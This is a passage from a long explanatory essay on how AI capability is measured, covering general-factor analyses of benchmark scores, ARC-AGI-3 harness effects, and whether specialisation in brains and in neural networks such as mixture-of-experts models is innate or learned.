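If dangerous rings appeared in one game in 10,000 and KataGo lost every one of those games, its success rate would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. But an opponent who knows how to create a ring can make one appear in almost every game. A rare failure can also become common without an opponent if a company starts using a system for a slightly different job.

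However, it is easier to find a failure than to predict one. The attack on KataGo revealed a weakness by making it lose, and researchers who search hard enough will find something that any system gets wrong. A test of understanding is more useful if its result predicts performance on some other task. Vafa and colleagues have the most direct evidence that a test can do this. Among the models they compared, those that did better on the inductive bias probe also did better when trained for new tasks that depended on the true state. But the researchers used artificial settings where they knew the true state, and the developer of a customer-service assistant has no complete description of it to test against.

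The two versions of Othello-GPT fit the same pattern. Li and colleagues' best probes were wrong about 9.4% of squares in the championship version and 1.7% in the random-game version, and only the championship version collapsed when someone changed its moves. Two networks are a small sample, and the ordinary count of legal moves had already ranked them in the same order. But the championship version's 95% score on that count was little indication that a few unusual moves would make it fail.

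The concept of understanding gives testers some guidance about which tests to write, beyond making them harder. A tester can change the surface of a problem while keeping the underlying situation the same, as when two opening sequences lead to the same board position, or change the situation while keeping the surface almost the same, as Ullman did by making the bag transparent. A system that relies on surface patterns will tend to fail one of these kinds of test, even if it does very well on many new questions like those it trained on. Inspecting the network can help explain a failure, but finding a useful representation inside it doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the network may not use that representation or another mechanism may override it.

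A question about understanding can therefore meet condition (c) by showing that an ordinary score measures the wrong thing for the job a builder has in mind. Bender and Koller predicted only that their octopus would fail some test, whereas these experiments give builders specific tests to run. Searle's question remains separate. If he had worked through KataGo's program by hand, he would have lost to the same ring strategy, and with a program that had no such weakness he would have won. On his view, running either program would not have given him any understanding of Go.

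## Whether abilities rise together and carry over to new tasks

KataGo plays Go better than any person but can't do anything else. In people, though, abilities tend to go together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, and researchers have since found this pattern in many cultures and in dogs and mice. If AI models show the same pattern, a developer who makes a model better at one thing might expect it to get better at others too.

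### How to extract a general factor

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they do so perfectly, and 0 if a high score on one test does not help predict the score on the other. In people, scores on tests of different mental abilities, such as vocabulary and memory, correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50.

Principal component analysis summarises such correlations. The analyst first rescales every test so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the average). The first principal component is then the weighted sum of these scores that varies most from person to person, among sums whose squared weights add up to 1.

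Suppose three tests each correlate with the others at 0.6. Since no test stands out, each gets the same weight, 1/√3, and the variance of the sum is

(1/3) × (1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.6) = 2.2.

The 6 is there because each of the three pairs of tests counts twice. The three tests have a total variance of 3, so the first component accounts for 2.2/3, or about 73%. If the tests were uncorrelated, each component would account for 33%.

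These percentages are easy to misread because they depend on the number of tests and the method. With twelve tests that all correlate at 0.6, the first component would account for only 63% of the variance. Factor analysis, a related method, attributes only the variance that the tests share to the general factor, which gives 60% in the three-test case. In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance by one method and up to 60% by another.

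### Why one factor need not be one mechanism

Spearman thought the general factor reflected a kind of mental energy that people have in different amounts. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations can arise without any such energy. If a mind contains 100 small, independent processes and each test draws on 60 of them at random, two tests will have about 36 processes in common. If a person's score on each test is the sum of how well its 60 processes work, the two tests correlate at 36/60, or 0.6. Three such tests would produce the 73% component above, although nothing in the mind corresponds to it.

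Abilities may also rise together because they help each other grow, as when reading enlarges a child's vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, therefore separates the well-established statistical factor from the claim that one capacity causes it, which psychologists still dispute. A mind made only of special-purpose modules could show a strong general factor if most tests used several modules at once.

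The factor also doesn't show how able anyone is. Programs that are all very weak at chess, arithmetic and spelling could still have perfectly correlated scores on the three. Finding a general factor in AI models is therefore not the same as finding general AI in the broad sense.

### The general factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, treated models like people taking a battery of tests. For the published version, they downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face in March 2024. Many of the models were near copies, so they cut the sample to 591. The twelve tests covered mathematics, common sense, reading and specialised knowledge such as law and medicine.

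The correlations between tests were all positive, averaging 0.73. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, more than is typical in people. Some of the difference probably comes from the tests. Models don't get tired, so they can answer thousands of questions, and long tests give steadier scores that correlate more strongly. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. All the tests were also in text, and none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed.

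Even the number of factors depends on the choice of tests. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that a 2023 study by Burnell and others found three factors in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a more varied set of benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. It covers models with at least eight scores and benchmarks created since 2023, including tests of advanced mathematics, programming, video and operating a computer. The first component explained about half the variance, and all the weights listed for it were positive. No model had a score on every benchmark, so Epoch filled the gaps with estimates based on the nearest matches in the data. These estimates may have made the scores look more alike than they are.

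A second component was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at long tasks with tools but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the title includes the word "Claudiness".

Epoch also combines benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. As Epoch AI explains, it fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each benchmark, which gives the score to expect from a model at any point on the index. Such a curve has the form

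expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C − d)</sup>),

where C is the model's index value, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise. If a is 0.2, a model five points above a benchmark's difficulty should score about 73% on it, and one fifteen points above should score 95%. Because easy and hard benchmarks share a scale, the index can compare models that never took the same test. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at about 162, with a margin of roughly three points either way for the newer model.

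The index would produce one number for each model even if abilities were unrelated. The evidence for a general dimension is that this number predicts the separate scores well. Equal gains on the index need not be equal gains in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 need not be as large an improvement in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100.

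### Size, effort and the correlation

Test scores may correlate simply because some models are bigger, newer and more expensive than others. A model from 2025 does better than one from 2019 on almost everything, so scores on any two tests will correlate if the sample includes both. Epoch AI compared model rankings across benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, but warned that a wide range of release dates pushes such figures up.

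Size or training effort could in principle produce the whole pattern of correlations. If two tests each correlate with training effort at 0.85 and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72.

Ilić and Gignac knew the number of weights for most of their models, and this measure of size correlated with the general factor at 0.54. If each test correlated with size that strongly, and size were all the tests shared, the tests would correlate with each other at only about 0.29. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the average correlation of 0.73 between tests. But size is a poor measure of the effort put into training, since two models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts of text. Ilić and Gignac had too little information to examine the other causes.

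Krakauer took 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks and tried to remove the effect of time. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date, then analysed how far each model fell above or below the line. The first component's share of the variance dropped from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. This is some evidence of a common factor beyond steady progress, though the sample is small and models released in the same month can still differ greatly in size and cost.

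*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) took the objection further, using a large set of results from a public leaderboard to argue that the dominant factor in studies like Ilić and Gignac's mostly stands in for model size. Kearns's alternative statistical model treats size as a cause of several separate abilities, which in turn cause the scores, with some measurement error. That model removed the dominant factor and fitted the data better by measures that penalise unnecessary complexity. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis better than a method that uses the main components of benchmark scores in place of size.

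Even if Kearns is right, it still matters how size or effort raises the scores. Suppose a developer makes a network larger, trains it on more text and does nothing else, and it improves at law, arithmetic and programming together. For a builder, that is a general method in Sutton's sense, whether or not the network contains one general ability. Suppose instead that the developer pays one team to collect legal documents, another to write arithmetic problems and a third to set programming tasks. The scores would again rise together, but only because the developer paid for separate work on each subject.

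Epoch AI calls these two situations "deep" and "contingent", and says benchmark scores would look much the same in both. It takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent account, because Anthropic concentrated on programming with tools and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training tasks is stronger evidence, but not conclusive, since training on those tasks might also help with others. In the contingent case, AI could still gain a very broad range of abilities, as long as somebody kept paying for each improvement.

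Krakauer found that the first component's share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released in or after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. This would fit a shift towards specialisation, but the later group had only four models.

### Uneven abilities

Correlations can also hide a weakness that all models share. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with scores on other tests, and the test drops out of the analysis. Comparing models with people, instead of with one another, reveals such gaps.

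In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of an educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification based on a century of test results, and adapted human psychological tests to measure them. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 would count as AGI.

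| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

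GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what it learns from recent experience, such as a user's correction from last week. Few people have abilities this uneven. The gains between the two models were also uneven, as the reasoning score rose by seven points and the speed score didn't change.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still used GPT-4 and GPT-5 as its examples, so the total of 57 is over a year out of date as a guide to the best models. Some of the gaps may have closed since then.

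The total also depends on a debatable choice of weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system unable to store memories loses only ten points, although it might be odd to call such a system generally intelligent. An ordinary average lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because one of its scores is zero. That seems too harsh for a model that can do so much. The separate scores are more useful to a builder than either total. For example, an assistant that works with the same client for months needs long-term memory, but a tool that translates single documents doesn't.

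### Learning a game without instructions

None of this shows directly whether abilities carry over to unfamiliar tasks, because a developer may have trained a model on tasks like those in the benchmarks. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual and seeing whether the results match their general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

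The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure how efficiently a solver learns, which is how Chollet defines intelligence. This brings them closer than most benchmarks to what Hassabis meant by "general" in his exchange with LeCun. In the first two versions, the solver works out the rule behind a puzzle from a few examples. In ARC-AGI-3, the solver plays simple turn-based games on a two-dimensional grid without instructions. It has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win.

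In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize says it set a human standard by having about 500 members of the public play its games, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and recording the median number of actions among those who completed each level. A model's score depends on how much it completes and how efficiently it plays compared with people. People have solved all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public ones.

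When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a different one. These scores are for games outside the public set.

### Two harnesses, one model

The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but it has to select what to keep. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses features the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's earlier private reasoning and condenses long conversations when space runs out.

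ARC Prize ran Astra with both, at several settings for how much reasoning it does before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best run with the standard harness.

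OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory made so much difference. OpenAI examined attempts by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

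The adapter stores and condenses what the model has already worked out. It contains no hints about the games, and a developer could use the same features for programming or legal research. Astra had to discover the games' rules itself. ARC Prize found that it recorded them in a compact private shorthand, such as which control moved which part of a mechanism.

Memory alone wasn't enough to produce Astra's 99.9%, since Sol had similar help and scored 38.3%. That comparison is rough because the two tests used different games. A fairer one is on the standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. Astra is evidently much better than Sol at learning these games, and better still when it can remember its own reasoning. The generality therefore belongs to the model and its memory together, though the model does the reasoning.

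ARC Prize keeps both scores because they serve different purposes. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, managing its own notes, and it uses that harness to compare companies' models on equal terms. A business choosing a model for real work should care more about results with the harness it will use. Someone who used either score for the other purpose would be misled, so condition (c) can apply to a test even when all its scores are accurate.

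More elaborate harnesses make it even harder to separate a model's ability from what its tools contribute. In one called PRO-LONG, Astra could run its own code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats this as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had no such help. But Astra wrote the tools during the game, and its performance would be much weaker evidence of general ability if an engineer had written them beforehand.

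This distinction matters for a later claim from Strands Agents, which makes software for building such systems. It reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. If the result holds up, near-perfect play doesn't require Astra or OpenAI's particular features. The figure is the vendor's own, and it would be weaker evidence if anyone adjusted the harness to suit these games.

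### Beyond the games

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more trial and error than people, even when they succeeded. The result counts against the view that machines learn slowly and can make up for it only with vast experience. But the action count covers only experience within the game. Astra also had an enormous amount of experience from training, possibly including many puzzle games, and a developer can prepare a model for hidden games by training it on invented ones of the same type.

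OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that people might look back on it as the model that brought AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers were more doubtful, and thought Astra's record scores relied heavily on optimised prompts. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the same action in the same position always has the same effect. By contrast, someone who takes over a failing shop has to learn from customers who change their minds, may not find out for months whether a decision was right, and has to remember what went wrong half a year earlier.

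## Whether specialisation is built in or learned, in brains and in networks

We can't tell from GPT-6 Astra's scores whether it has one broad ability or many narrow ones that work together. The same problem arises with people, because many small, independent processes can produce a general factor in test scores, as Godfrey Thomson showed. To tell the difference, researchers have to look inside the system. They have found a great deal of specialisation in brains, and some people take this as a reason to build AI from specialised parts.

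The statement that the brain is modular can mean at least three things:

- Its regions differ in function, so that one mainly handles faces and another language.
- These differences are innate, meaning that genes largely fix them before experience has much effect.
- The regions are sealed off from one another, which is what Fodor meant by encapsulation.

Specialisation, innateness and isolation from other parts can each occur without the others. An accountant and an electrician do different jobs, but both learned their work, and they can talk to each other freely. If specialised brain regions form through learning, AI developers might get specialised parts by training a single system, without designing any of them.

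### Regions that do different jobs

Brain damage provides some of the oldest evidence that regions differ in function. Some people lose the ability to recognise faces, usually after damage to the underside of the brain near the back, especially on the right. They may not recognise their own family by sight, but they still know them by voice and can tell a cup from a jug. Neurologists have also described patients with the opposite problem, who recognise faces but struggle with ordinary objects. This second pattern should not occur if both tasks use one mechanism and faces are simply harder to tell apart.

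Evidence from a newer method supports the same conclusion. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* describes networks trained only to reproduce the responses of particular brain areas. Researchers then tested what each network's internal representations were good for. The network modelled on the fusiform face area, the region most closely associated with faces, was the best at telling individual faces apart, better even than a network trained on a task instead of on brain responses.

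To find the brain's language areas, researchers compare people's brain activity while they read English sentences with their activity while they read strings of non-words such as "REDENTION ZOOD CRE". According to *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025), this comparison reliably identifies areas that take part in language processing but not in other functions.

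Other regions, in parts of the frontal and parietal lobes, become more active when almost any task gets harder. Neuroscientists call these the multiple-demand regions. Researchers find them by scanning people during easy and hard versions of several tasks, such as remembering a few locations or many, and looking for regions that are more active in the hard version of every task. A scan averages over a huge number of neurons, so these regions could contain separate groups of specialised cells side by side. But at the scale that scans can measure, the brain has both specialised and general regions.

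Brain maps can also make specialisation look sharper than it is. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) gives the example of maps that colour each patch of the primary visual cortex by the eye it responds to more strongly. These maps show crisp stripes, although most cells respond to both eyes.

### A region for reading

Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so natural selection can't have produced a brain region for it. Yet readers have such a region, the visual word form area, a patch of cortex on the left side that responds strongly to words in a script they know. It responds much less to writing in adults who never learned to read.

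The specialisation must therefore be learned, yet it appears in roughly the same place in nearly every reader, whatever the script. The likely explanation is that this region already suits reading, because it handles detailed shapes and has good connections to the language areas. Its role in reading may not depend on sight, since Makin and Krakauer report that sighted people who learned to read Braille by touch also used it.

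Reading is a learned skill, yet it has its own brain region in a predictable place, the visual word form area. Damage near this region can leave someone unable to read but still able to speak and write. Similar evidence about other abilities, such as face recognition, therefore doesn't show that they are innate. It supports only the claim that brain regions differ in function.

### Rerouted senses

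Researchers can test innateness more directly by looking at what a brain region does when it receives unusual input. In the most famous experiments, surgeons redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the relay station that normally passes sound to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets grew up, patches of their auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, as visual cortex does.

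In a follow-up study, researchers trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The animals could still detect lights after the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay. When they destroyed the rewired auditory cortex instead, light detection on that side fell sharply, but the animals could still detect sounds. The ferrets were therefore using the rewired auditory cortex to see.

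Makin and Krakauer accept these results but deny that the ferrets' brains reorganised. By their strict definition, a region has reorganised only if it receives a new kind of input, performs a computation that it normally could not, and thereby affects behaviour. The ferrets detected lights, but the test did not require them to use the new sensitivity to angles, and auditory cortex already detects signals. The original researchers also suggested that the main sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they get. Nobody knows whether the surgery would have worked if it had sent signals from the eyes to the frontal lobes, which have a different structure.

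People born blind provide a more natural case. Early studies found activity in their primary visual cortex when they read Braille or listened to complex sounds. In one experiment, briefly disrupting the back of the brain with magnetic stimulation doubled the errors blind people made in reading Braille. This seems to show that touch had taken over unused visual cortex.

Makin and Krakauer find it suspicious that the stimulation did more harm there than over the brain's touch area for the reading hand. Its effects also spread, so the disruption may have happened elsewhere. Later studies found most of the responses to touch and sound in higher visual areas, which often responded to the same kinds of things as they do in sighted people. For instance, one such area responds to the sight of body parts in sighted people and to the feel of a hand's shape in blind people.

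Experiments on deaf cats gave the same result, with better evidence of cause and effect. Researchers temporarily switched off small areas of cortex by cooling them. When they cooled an area that hearing cats use to locate sounds, deaf cats had trouble locating things by sight, but hearing cats did not. When they cooled a visual area, both groups failed to locate things by sight. In deaf cats, the sound-locating area had apparently started to help with this visual task, but it couldn't replace the visual cortex. Cooling the primary auditory cortex had no effect on the deaf cats' vision.

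People can also gain sight after years without it. Surgeons have removed dense cataracts from children as old as 12 who were born with them. The children could see something immediately and even experienced the Ponzo illusion, in which converging railway tracks make two equal lines look unequal. That would be odd if another function had taken over their visual cortex, though some may have had a little vision before surgery.

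Makin and Krakauer conclude that the brain adapts by strengthening what is already there, within the limits of its inherited structure. They discuss chosen examples rather than attempting a complete review, and their strict definition of reorganisation makes it hard to demonstrate. But they show that a region's responses to a new sense are weak evidence that the region can learn any job. The evidence fits a mixture in which genes determine much of what a region is suited to do, while experience affects which inputs it uses and, as with reading, which skills it supports.

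### The universal learning machine

In 2015 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, called the brain a *universal learning machine*. He hypothesised that people learn all the important methods they use to think, and that genes supply only the learning and reward systems, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits. He presented this as a rival to Cosmides and Tooby's view that evolution built many specialised mechanisms into the mind.

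One of his arguments is that genes can't carry enough information to specify a brain in detail. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. It takes about 37 bits to pick out one neuron from 100 billion, so a list giving the target of every connection would need about

10<sup>14</sup> × 37 = 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits.

The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 6 billion bits. A list of every connection in the brain would be some 600,000 times too long to fit. The genome therefore can't specify each connection, but specialisation can still be innate, because a short instruction such as "connect this area to the eyes and make its cells sensitive to edges" can shape a large region.

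Cannell also relied on the rewired ferrets, blind people who navigate by echoes and process them with "visual" cortex, and the success of neural networks that learn by simple general methods. He considered the evidence from the ferrets and blind people decisive against complex innate circuits in the cortex.

Critics objected that the same regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and to a large extent in other species. Damage to one region can cause a lasting disability, although one might expect a universal learner to train another region to do its work. Many animals can also do complicated things within hours of birth. Critics added that the rewired regions don't work as well as the normal ones.

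Cannell answered that brain regions may have consistent jobs because of where they are and what they connect to. The visual cortex becomes visual because signals from the eyes arrive there. He added that damaging a computer destroys the software stored on it, however the software got there, so a disability doesn't show that the lost ability was innate. These are good replies to the arguments from location and damage. He also said that people recover from serious brain injuries by relearning what they lost, but children who have a stroke around the time of birth, when a universal learner should be at its most flexible, often have lifelong disabilities.

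Language is a partial exception. Some of these children develop normal language using areas on the right side of the brain that mirror the usual ones on the left. But Makin and Krakauer note that these right-side areas are also active during language in people with undamaged brains, so they already had some role in it.

Makin and Krakauer's own explanation of the ferret results is compatible with a weaker version of Cannell's view. If the main sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they receive, evolution may have used one general design for a large part of the cortex. That would not show that all of the cortex is interchangeable, or that people learn all their methods of thought.

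### How far regions are sealed off

Evidence that brain regions differ, even innately, does not show that they are encapsulated. The Müller-Lyer illusion is still a good example of knowledge failing to change perception, but regions exchange plenty of information. Makin and Krakauer cite evidence that most of the cortex responds to more than one sense. When sighted people hear something, researchers can identify its category from activity in higher visual areas with better-than-chance accuracy.

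However, information can reach a region without affecting what it does. In the hearing cats, some cells in the sound-locating area responded to sights, but cooling the area did not harm the cats' vision.

*Global workspace theory*, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, tries to explain how the brain's processes can be separate and still share information. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that specialised processors do most of the brain's work in parallel and largely in isolation. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to all of them. For example, a driver may keep to a lane without thinking about it, but a sign saying that the bridge is closed can affect the route, the conversation and plans for dinner. Dehaene and Naccache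 also use the theory to explain consciousness, but its account of how information spreads could be true even if that explanation is wrong.

### Specialisation that appears in training

Artificial networks allow a cleaner test of whether specialisation has to be innate, because researchers know exactly what they built in. *A tale of two lexica* recounts a 2022 study in which Katharina Dobs and colleagues asked why brains process faces and objects separately. They trained two networks with the same architecture, one to categorise faces and the other objects. Each did worse than the other at the task it hadn't been trained for, so the features useful for faces are evidently not the best ones for objects.

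Dobs and colleagues also trained a network on both tasks at once. Training it to do both well was enough to produce separate pathways, which they had not built in. Removing the units that mattered most for faces harmed face recognition much more than object recognition, and the reverse was true of the units that mattered most for objects.

This removes one reason for thinking that face regions in the brain must be innate. It doesn't prove that they arise the same way, since babies don't get millions of labelled photographs. But a newborn with only a tendency to look at faces would still get plenty of practice with them.

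Researchers have also used the test with sentences and non-words to search for language areas in language models. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) describes a 2024 study by AlKhamissi and colleagues that found a subset of units this way and switched them off, which made the models significantly worse at linguistic tasks. A language model could have a distinct language area because it also does arithmetic, writes code and answers questions about what people believe, and different units could specialise in different tasks.

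*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) examines agreement, the rule that makes "the dogs bark" correct and "the dogs barks" wrong. Languages have several kinds of agreement. For each kind, researchers compared a model's activity on correct and incorrect sentences and picked out the 1% of units whose activity differed most reliably. The sets of units for different kinds overlapped, so the model apparently processes similar rules together instead of using a separate part for each.

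But the way researchers search for specialised units can affect what they find. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports tests for units specific to Chinese or English in 17 models. Removing the Chinese units hurt Chinese significantly more than English in every model, but removing the English units did not reliably hurt English more than Chinese. A unit may be very active during English text but make little difference to the model's predictions, so ranking units by activity gives a different list from ranking them by their effect on errors. The claim that passed every check was that most models have some language-specific structure somewhere.

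### What the experts are expert in

In the networks of Dobs and colleagues, any separation had to emerge within one undivided structure. Many large language models, by contrast, have divisions built in. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, some layers contain smaller networks called experts, and a router of the kind Salatiello recommends chooses a few of them for each token. The router and the experts learn together, and developers don't normally assign subjects to the experts.

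In one common design, the router gives each expert a score *s* and keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores. The layer's output is

Σ w<sub>i</sub> × E<sub>i</sub>(x), where w<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ e<sup>s<sub>j</sub></sup>.

Here x is the list of numbers representing the token, E<sub>i</sub>(x) is expert *i*'s output, and both sums include only the chosen experts. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the router keeps the top two. The first gets a weight of 0.73 and the second 0.27, and the other two are not run. Each such layer has its own experts and selects among them separately, so a single token may pass through dozens of different combinations of experts.

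Researchers disagree about how far experts specialise in subjects such as law or biology, as their name suggests. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes one camp that thinks they specialise in broad subjects such as coding, and another that thinks they mostly handle surface features of grammar. Its own analysis finds that experts tend to perform precise operations that are narrower than a subject, though often within one. In its examples, experts in early layers deal with the parts of words, those in the middle with sentence structure, deeper ones with knowledge of particular subjects, and the last ones with formatting.

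Other studies find different amounts of specialisation in different models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) measured how strongly routers favoured each expert for Hebrew and for English text. In a Qwen model that had completed only its first stage of training, 56.2% of experts had a measurable preference for one language, compared with only about a quarter in a similar Nemotron model. *MoE Lens* (2026) found some specialisation by subject, but also that the models it tested relied mainly on a few experts, with the others adding little to the final predictions.

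Some of the disagreement may come from treating the expert as the natural unit of specialisation. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) examined individual neurons and found many that specialise in a subject. They cluster in a few experts, which explains why routers favour certain experts for certain subjects. But the neurons for different subjects overlap, and whole experts do not divide clearly by subject.

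Because the subjects overlap, a developer who makes a smaller model for legal work by keeping only the experts used for law may delete neurons that legal work needs. The same study had some success with keeping one shared set of neurons that matter across several subjects. This saved memory and computation and preserved ability about as well as removing whole experts did.

### A workspace that nobody designed

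Work at Anthropic suggests that language models develop something like the shared workspace that H. Clark Barrett proposed for a modular mind. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, began by looking inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for concepts that the model was ready to put into words, whether or not it went on to do so. For each layer ℓ they calculated

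J<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂h<sub>final</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ</sub>.

h<sub>ℓ</sub> is the list of internal numbers at that layer, and h<sub>final</sub> is the list from which the model predicts the next token. The formula measures how a small change in the first list affects the second, averaged over a thousand passages and over the current and later positions in the text. From this they worked out which pattern of internal numbers tends to make the model output each word. They call the space of these patterns, with only a few active at once, the J-space.

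The J-space contained steps in the model's reasoning. Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model had "spider" in its J-space, although the word appeared in neither the text nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, swaps produced the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time.

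A shared workspace should also let many processes use the same item. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to the right one for China. Across sixteen types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked most often for countries and least often for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or the method may miss them because it only finds concepts that match a single token.

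Routine work mostly bypassed the J-space. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

Suppressing the ten strongest J-space patterns at each position, over a wide band of layers, had a similarly uneven effect. The model could still judge the sentiment of text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It did better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

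The workspace is also small, accounting for less than 10% of the variation in the model's internal numbers. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the workspace held only about six at a time across all the relevant layers combined.

Dehaene and Naccache emphasise that the language model's architecture did not separate a workspace from other processing, and that training did not explicitly encourage one. They also describe differences from the brain. Their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space consists of patterns across ordinary units that also carry other information. Signals in the brain can circulate in loops, but within one step of a language model they only move forward through the layers.

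Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of clearly encapsulated modules. So the model seems to have a shared workspace without the specialised, sealed-off processors that the workspace connects in the theory. Most of these results come from Anthropic's own models, but the method also works on open models, so other researchers can check them.

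### From modular brains to hand-built modules

Networks can develop parts with different functions when training rewards them, so finding such differences between brain regions is not enough to show that engineers should build AI from separately designed parts. Strong evidence that the brain's specialisations were innate would help that argument a little, since it would suggest that learning alone was not enough for animals. But a machine that learns from far more data than an animal might not need the same built-in specialisation.

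Copying the brain's divisions may also fail to reproduce its specialisation. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built small artificial networks with separate modules and found that the modules often did not take on different jobs. Specialisation emerged only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and tended to appear when the network had very limited resources. It also changed over time, depending on when information passed between the modules and how much could pass. The networks were deliberately simple, so the exact conditions may differ in large models. Even so, a team that trains a vision module and a planning module together should test whether each performs its intended function.

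The brain evidence gives builders a reason to think carefully about the structure a network has before training. The reading area forms where existing connections suit it, and the rewired ferrets could use their auditory cortex to see partly because it already resembled visual cortex. Developers similarly set a network's starting structure when they decide how many experts a layer has and how many of them the router may use. Training then determines what the experts do.

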